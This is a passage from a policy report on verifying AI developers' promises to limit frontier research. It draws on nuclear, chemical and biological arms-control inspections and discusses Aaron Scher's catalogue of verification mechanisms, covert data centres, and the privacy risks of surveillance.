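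Iraq had signed the treaty and accepted these inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that its nuclear weapons programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected (Hirsch 2004). Estimates before the war had put Iraq at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb. Much of the work took place far from declared sites. Iraq also did some of it at inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings on a routine visit. The first sign that Iraq had enriched uranium came from microscopic particles on the clothing of hostages it had held.

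The IAEA already had the right to request a "special inspection" anywhere in a state. By about 2008 it had requested only one over suspected undeclared activity, in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. DFAT's paper suggests that the longer the agency went without using the power, the less likely it became to use it, because any use seemed more exceptional.

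In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. A state that adopts it must report much more, including:

- its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years;
- related research that involves no nuclear material;
- the manufacture of parts for enrichment centrifuges;
- nuclear-related imports and exports.

IAEA inspectors can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, sometimes with two hours' notice or less. They can visit other places with 24 hours' notice to resolve a question or inconsistency in the information they hold. The agency's summary, *Strengthening measures*, also lists collecting environmental samples beyond declared locations. Sampling helps because a state can empty a building overnight but will struggle to remove every particle of uranium.

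By 30 June 2025, the IAEA had protocols in force with 144 states. Even with these powers, the agency often cannot rule out hidden work. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. For 61 others, it could draw a conclusion only about declared material. Auditors of AI developers could make the same distinction in their reports, so readers do not mistake a clean check of declared work for a search that found nothing hidden.

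Most of the Protocol's reporting duties have a close equivalent for AI. A developer could report its planned data centres, its chip purchases and the research it commissions from others, even without a large training run. The auditor would then have more facts to compare, and a false declaration would have to agree with all of them. But inspectors still need to know where to look. DFAT's paper argues that stronger access rights would do little for an agency with no information about a specific location.

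### The chemical inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors broader rights. Member states declare their chemical weapons, the plants that made them and industrial sites that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then checks the declarations through routine, cooperative visits. It carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014 and visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society.

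Any member state that suspects a violation can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, which cannot refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Every year, the organisation trains its inspectors for such a request.

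A request for a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation, and the accused state may retaliate with one of its own. An inspection that found nothing could also make a guilty state look innocent. For years, the United States accused Iran of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that after the chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection instead of launching airstrikes.

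States have preferred less confrontational methods. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, and in March 2026 France took part in a joint request for clarification under the convention, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. The OPCW's director-general told member states the same month that its staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

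Syria shows that a successful check of declared weapons can leave other parts of a weapons programme hidden. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But its declaration left out facilities, materials and types of munition, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Syria declared 26 sites, and more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors knew the declaration was incomplete, but by 2026 they had settled only 7 of the 26 questions they had raised about it since 2014.

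The main discoveries came after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successor gave inspectors the access and documents that the old government had denied them for a decade. Guldogan (2026) reported in *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* that inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in May 2026.

Even then, some evidence disappeared before inspectors reached it. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed a visit because the area was unsafe, and the OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been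 destroyed at a scrapyard.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into a challenged site, and lets it log off computers there to protect secrets. Chemical residues may survive such a delay, but an AI developer could delete an experiment's code and logs within minutes. An AI inspection agreement would therefore have to make the developer freeze the relevant records as soon as the inspector made a request. It should require the same of the cloud provider, because the provider may hold copies that the developer cannot delete.

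An auditor could also make surprise visits routine, which would avoid the stigma of a challenge inspection and keep the right to visit from lapsing through disuse. Suppose a developer and its affiliates occupy 30 buildings, one of which contains a hidden cluster. If the auditor visited six at random each year, the chance of choosing that building would be 20% in one year and about 49% over three. The contract should also let the auditor go straight to a building named in a credible tip.

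Inspectors also need a secure budget. The OPCW's director-general warned in October 2026 that late payments by member states, particularly the United States, might force the organization to cut core work, including in Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

### The Soviet programme and a treaty without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The treaty therefore had no inspectors, and nobody verified counts of laboratories or germs. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union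 had a veto.

Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme in late 1971, just before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme became by far the largest of its kind in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Some of its 40 to 50 research and production facilities belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat's staff divided their time about evenly between new weapons and cures, according to the Federation's *Biopreparat*. A visitor who saw microbiologists growing dangerous bacteria could not have told from that alone whether they were working on a weapon or a cure.

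Other countries had some clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The decisive information came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British officials then pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed.

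Russia admitted to the programme in 1992 and agreed to open its military biological facilities to visits, but negotiations over access collapsed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Western countries had more success with civilian sites, where they paid to convert former weapons facilities to peaceful work and, through those projects, got enough access to confirm the conversion. An AI safety institute could similarly offer a developer help with testing or security in return for access to the teams involved, although a company with something to hide could decline.

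### Where AI differs from weapons

Software is much harder to count than nuclear material or munitions. The 42 unfilled aerial bombs that Syria destroyed in front of OPCW inspectors in August 2026 no longer exist, but a model that a developer deletes in front of an auditor may survive as a copy on a disk in another country. An inspector can establish which models run on declared computers, but nobody can count every copy.

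AI research also leaves no physical trace like the uranium dust on a scientist's clothes. A new ability in a released model could be a clue to hidden research, but Scher notes that researchers cannot yet predict well how the inputs to AI development affect what models can do. A surprising ability could also come from an ordinary training run that went better than expected. If the developer kept the model secret, outsiders could not examine its abilities at all.

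Small experiments are easy to hide. Eight chips were enough to develop many past innovations. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts and need large buildings, cooling equipment and a connection to the grid. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a site of that size. Baker and colleagues caution that finding a data centre does not show what it is used for, since the same building can serve customers by day and train a secret model at night.

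Permitted and forbidden work can look even more alike in AI than at Biopreparat, because a training run that a person approved may use the same code, data and chips as one that nobody approved.

On the other hand, there are far fewer places to search. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and most of the best chips come from a few manufacturers. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people are able to contribute to frontier research, although the number could be much lower or higher depending on who is counted. An investigator could plausibly map the leading developers' affiliates, suppliers and senior researchers, but that map would be less useful for finding an unknown group with a small cluster.

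### Checking a company and checking a state

A government investigating a company under its own law has powers an arms inspector lacks. It can obtain court orders, seize computers, examine tax and customs records, and question suppliers under oath. In the example of the $22 million rental, investigators could ask the largest cloud providers for any account that shared the developer's addresses, staff or bank details.

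These advantages weaken when the work crosses a border. A foreign affiliate may keep its records in a country that will not enforce the order, and its staff may have to obey local secrecy laws. Regulators could make the parent company responsible for producing its affiliates' records and treat failure to do so as a breach. A private auditor has only the rights in its contract, so the contract should name affiliates and contractors.

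When states check each other, the host state controls the police, the courts and often the suppliers. It can delay visas, close roads or instruct a data centre to falsify its records. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But someone else would still have to respond. The IAEA, for example, reports apparent violations to the Security Council, whose members may disagree about what to do.

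A government may also hide the work itself. The Soviet state ran Biopreparat, so a Soviet inspectorate would have been unlikely to expose it. In a democracy, a developer might do classified military research that its ordinary auditors are not allowed to see. The auditors should state that their conclusion excludes classified work, and a separate inspector with security clearance could examine that work.

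### Scher's catalogue of ways to check

Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* surveys 28 mechanisms in four groups. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He asks how governments could verify such a halt, but leaves open which research they would ban. The last column below gives this report's view of how the mechanisms would suit a single company's promise, which Scher does not discuss.

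| Group | Mechanisms, in Scher's order of priority | Use for one company's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to identify unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; leaders' emphasis on compliance; lie detection; sting operations | A contract can provide for whistleblowing and interviews; warrants and stings need legal authority |
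| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; statements signed by several employees; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in capability; controlled workplaces | Most could form part of an audit; checks on chip design and manufacture have little bearing |
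| Use of declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of models' inputs and outputs; review of training data; monitoring for banned experiments; restriction of chips to approved models | Useful if the company has limited the activity in question |
| Non-proliferation (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; preventing the spread of algorithms and data | Little, because the leading developers openly build such AI |

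Scher ranked the mechanisms informally by weighing their likely benefits against their cost, difficulty and effect on privacy. He did not test them. Five of the 28, including the whole non-proliferation group, are not verification in the usual sense, because they make violations less likely without showing whether one has happened.

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he favours automated code review and automated monitoring of what models are asked to do. He also places high value on reviewing large training runs for new methods.

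His choice of automated checks depends on a ban. If a treaty forbade AI research at a company, one agent writing a new training algorithm would be evidence of a breach. At Anthropic, where tens of thousands of agents run at once and many do permitted research, the same check would raise alerts all day. The checker would have to link each alert to a person's approval, which is slower and depends on the company's records.

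Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. A covert group could use one to test ideas and to run AI models that write code and plan experiments, and monitoring declared chips would reveal neither. The problem grows as AI takes over more research. A secret project today needs chips and rare experts, who might attract attention when they are recruited or disappear from public work. Once AI can do nearly all the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model.

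He remains unsure how easily countries could verify a ban, but he sees some reason for optimism because a ban would deter many people who would otherwise do frontier research. He guesses that total effort on such research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A voluntary promise by one company would not deter anyone else.

### Intelligence gathering, privacy and abuse

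Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared work without the developer's cooperation by intercepting communications, recruiting informants, examining satellite images and following payments for chips. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to use its own surveillance technology, such as satellites, and barred the other from interfering with it. Inspectors of AI developers could also search public sources such as research papers, job advertisements and planning applications, much as the IAEA systematically reads scientific literature for signs of nuclear work.

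But secret intelligence can be badly wrong. Western agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2002 American and British agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which inspectors never found after the invasion. An inspector should use intelligence to choose where to look, then seek evidence that the accused party and other outsiders can examine.

Surveillance can also seriously harm people who have done nothing wrong. As a model of leaders insisting on compliance, Scher cites a 1973 order by James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, that told staff to report any activity outside the agency's legal powers. The resulting reports described how the CIA had opened Americans' mail and watched journalists. An agency with permission to monitor AI researchers could gradually begin similar abuses, especially if some of those researchers criticised the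 government.

Lie detectors could also harm innocent researchers. Scher includes them, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers secretly work on a banned project, and a test flags 80% of them along with 10% of everyone else. It would flag 16 of the secret workers and about 2,000 innocent people. More than 99% of those flagged would be innocent, and an employer might quietly stop promoting them.

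Monitoring software on work devices is less error-prone, but it records private messages, health problems and complaints about managers. It could also expose employees who talk to auditors. Scher suggests automated analysis to limit what inspectors see. He also considers banning personal phones from workplaces when people might evade the software. A ban might be reasonable for a small team that handles model weights. Extending it to every researcher would be hard to justify for checking a voluntary limit, and would probably drive some of the best witnesses out of the company.

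Scher warns that bad actors could use verification powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher proposes that international searches require approval from an international judge accepted by the host country. A domestic search of a developer should also require a judge's approval, cover named projects and dates, and oblige investigators to delete unrelated personal data.

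The Additional Protocol suggests a sensible order for using these powers, because it requires broad information first and grants wider access when that information is inconsistent. A regulator could begin with chip sales, rental payments and electricity use, which reveal little about anyone's private life. If a payment had no matching cluster, the regulator would order the records preserved, ask for an explanation and visit the site. It would seek a warrant for particular people's messages only if the visit left a specific suspicion. This approach would probably find 5,000 rented chips but would be very unlikely to find eight in a spare room. Looking for those would mean searching homes and small offices without specific evidence, and a company's promise about its own research could not justify such searches.
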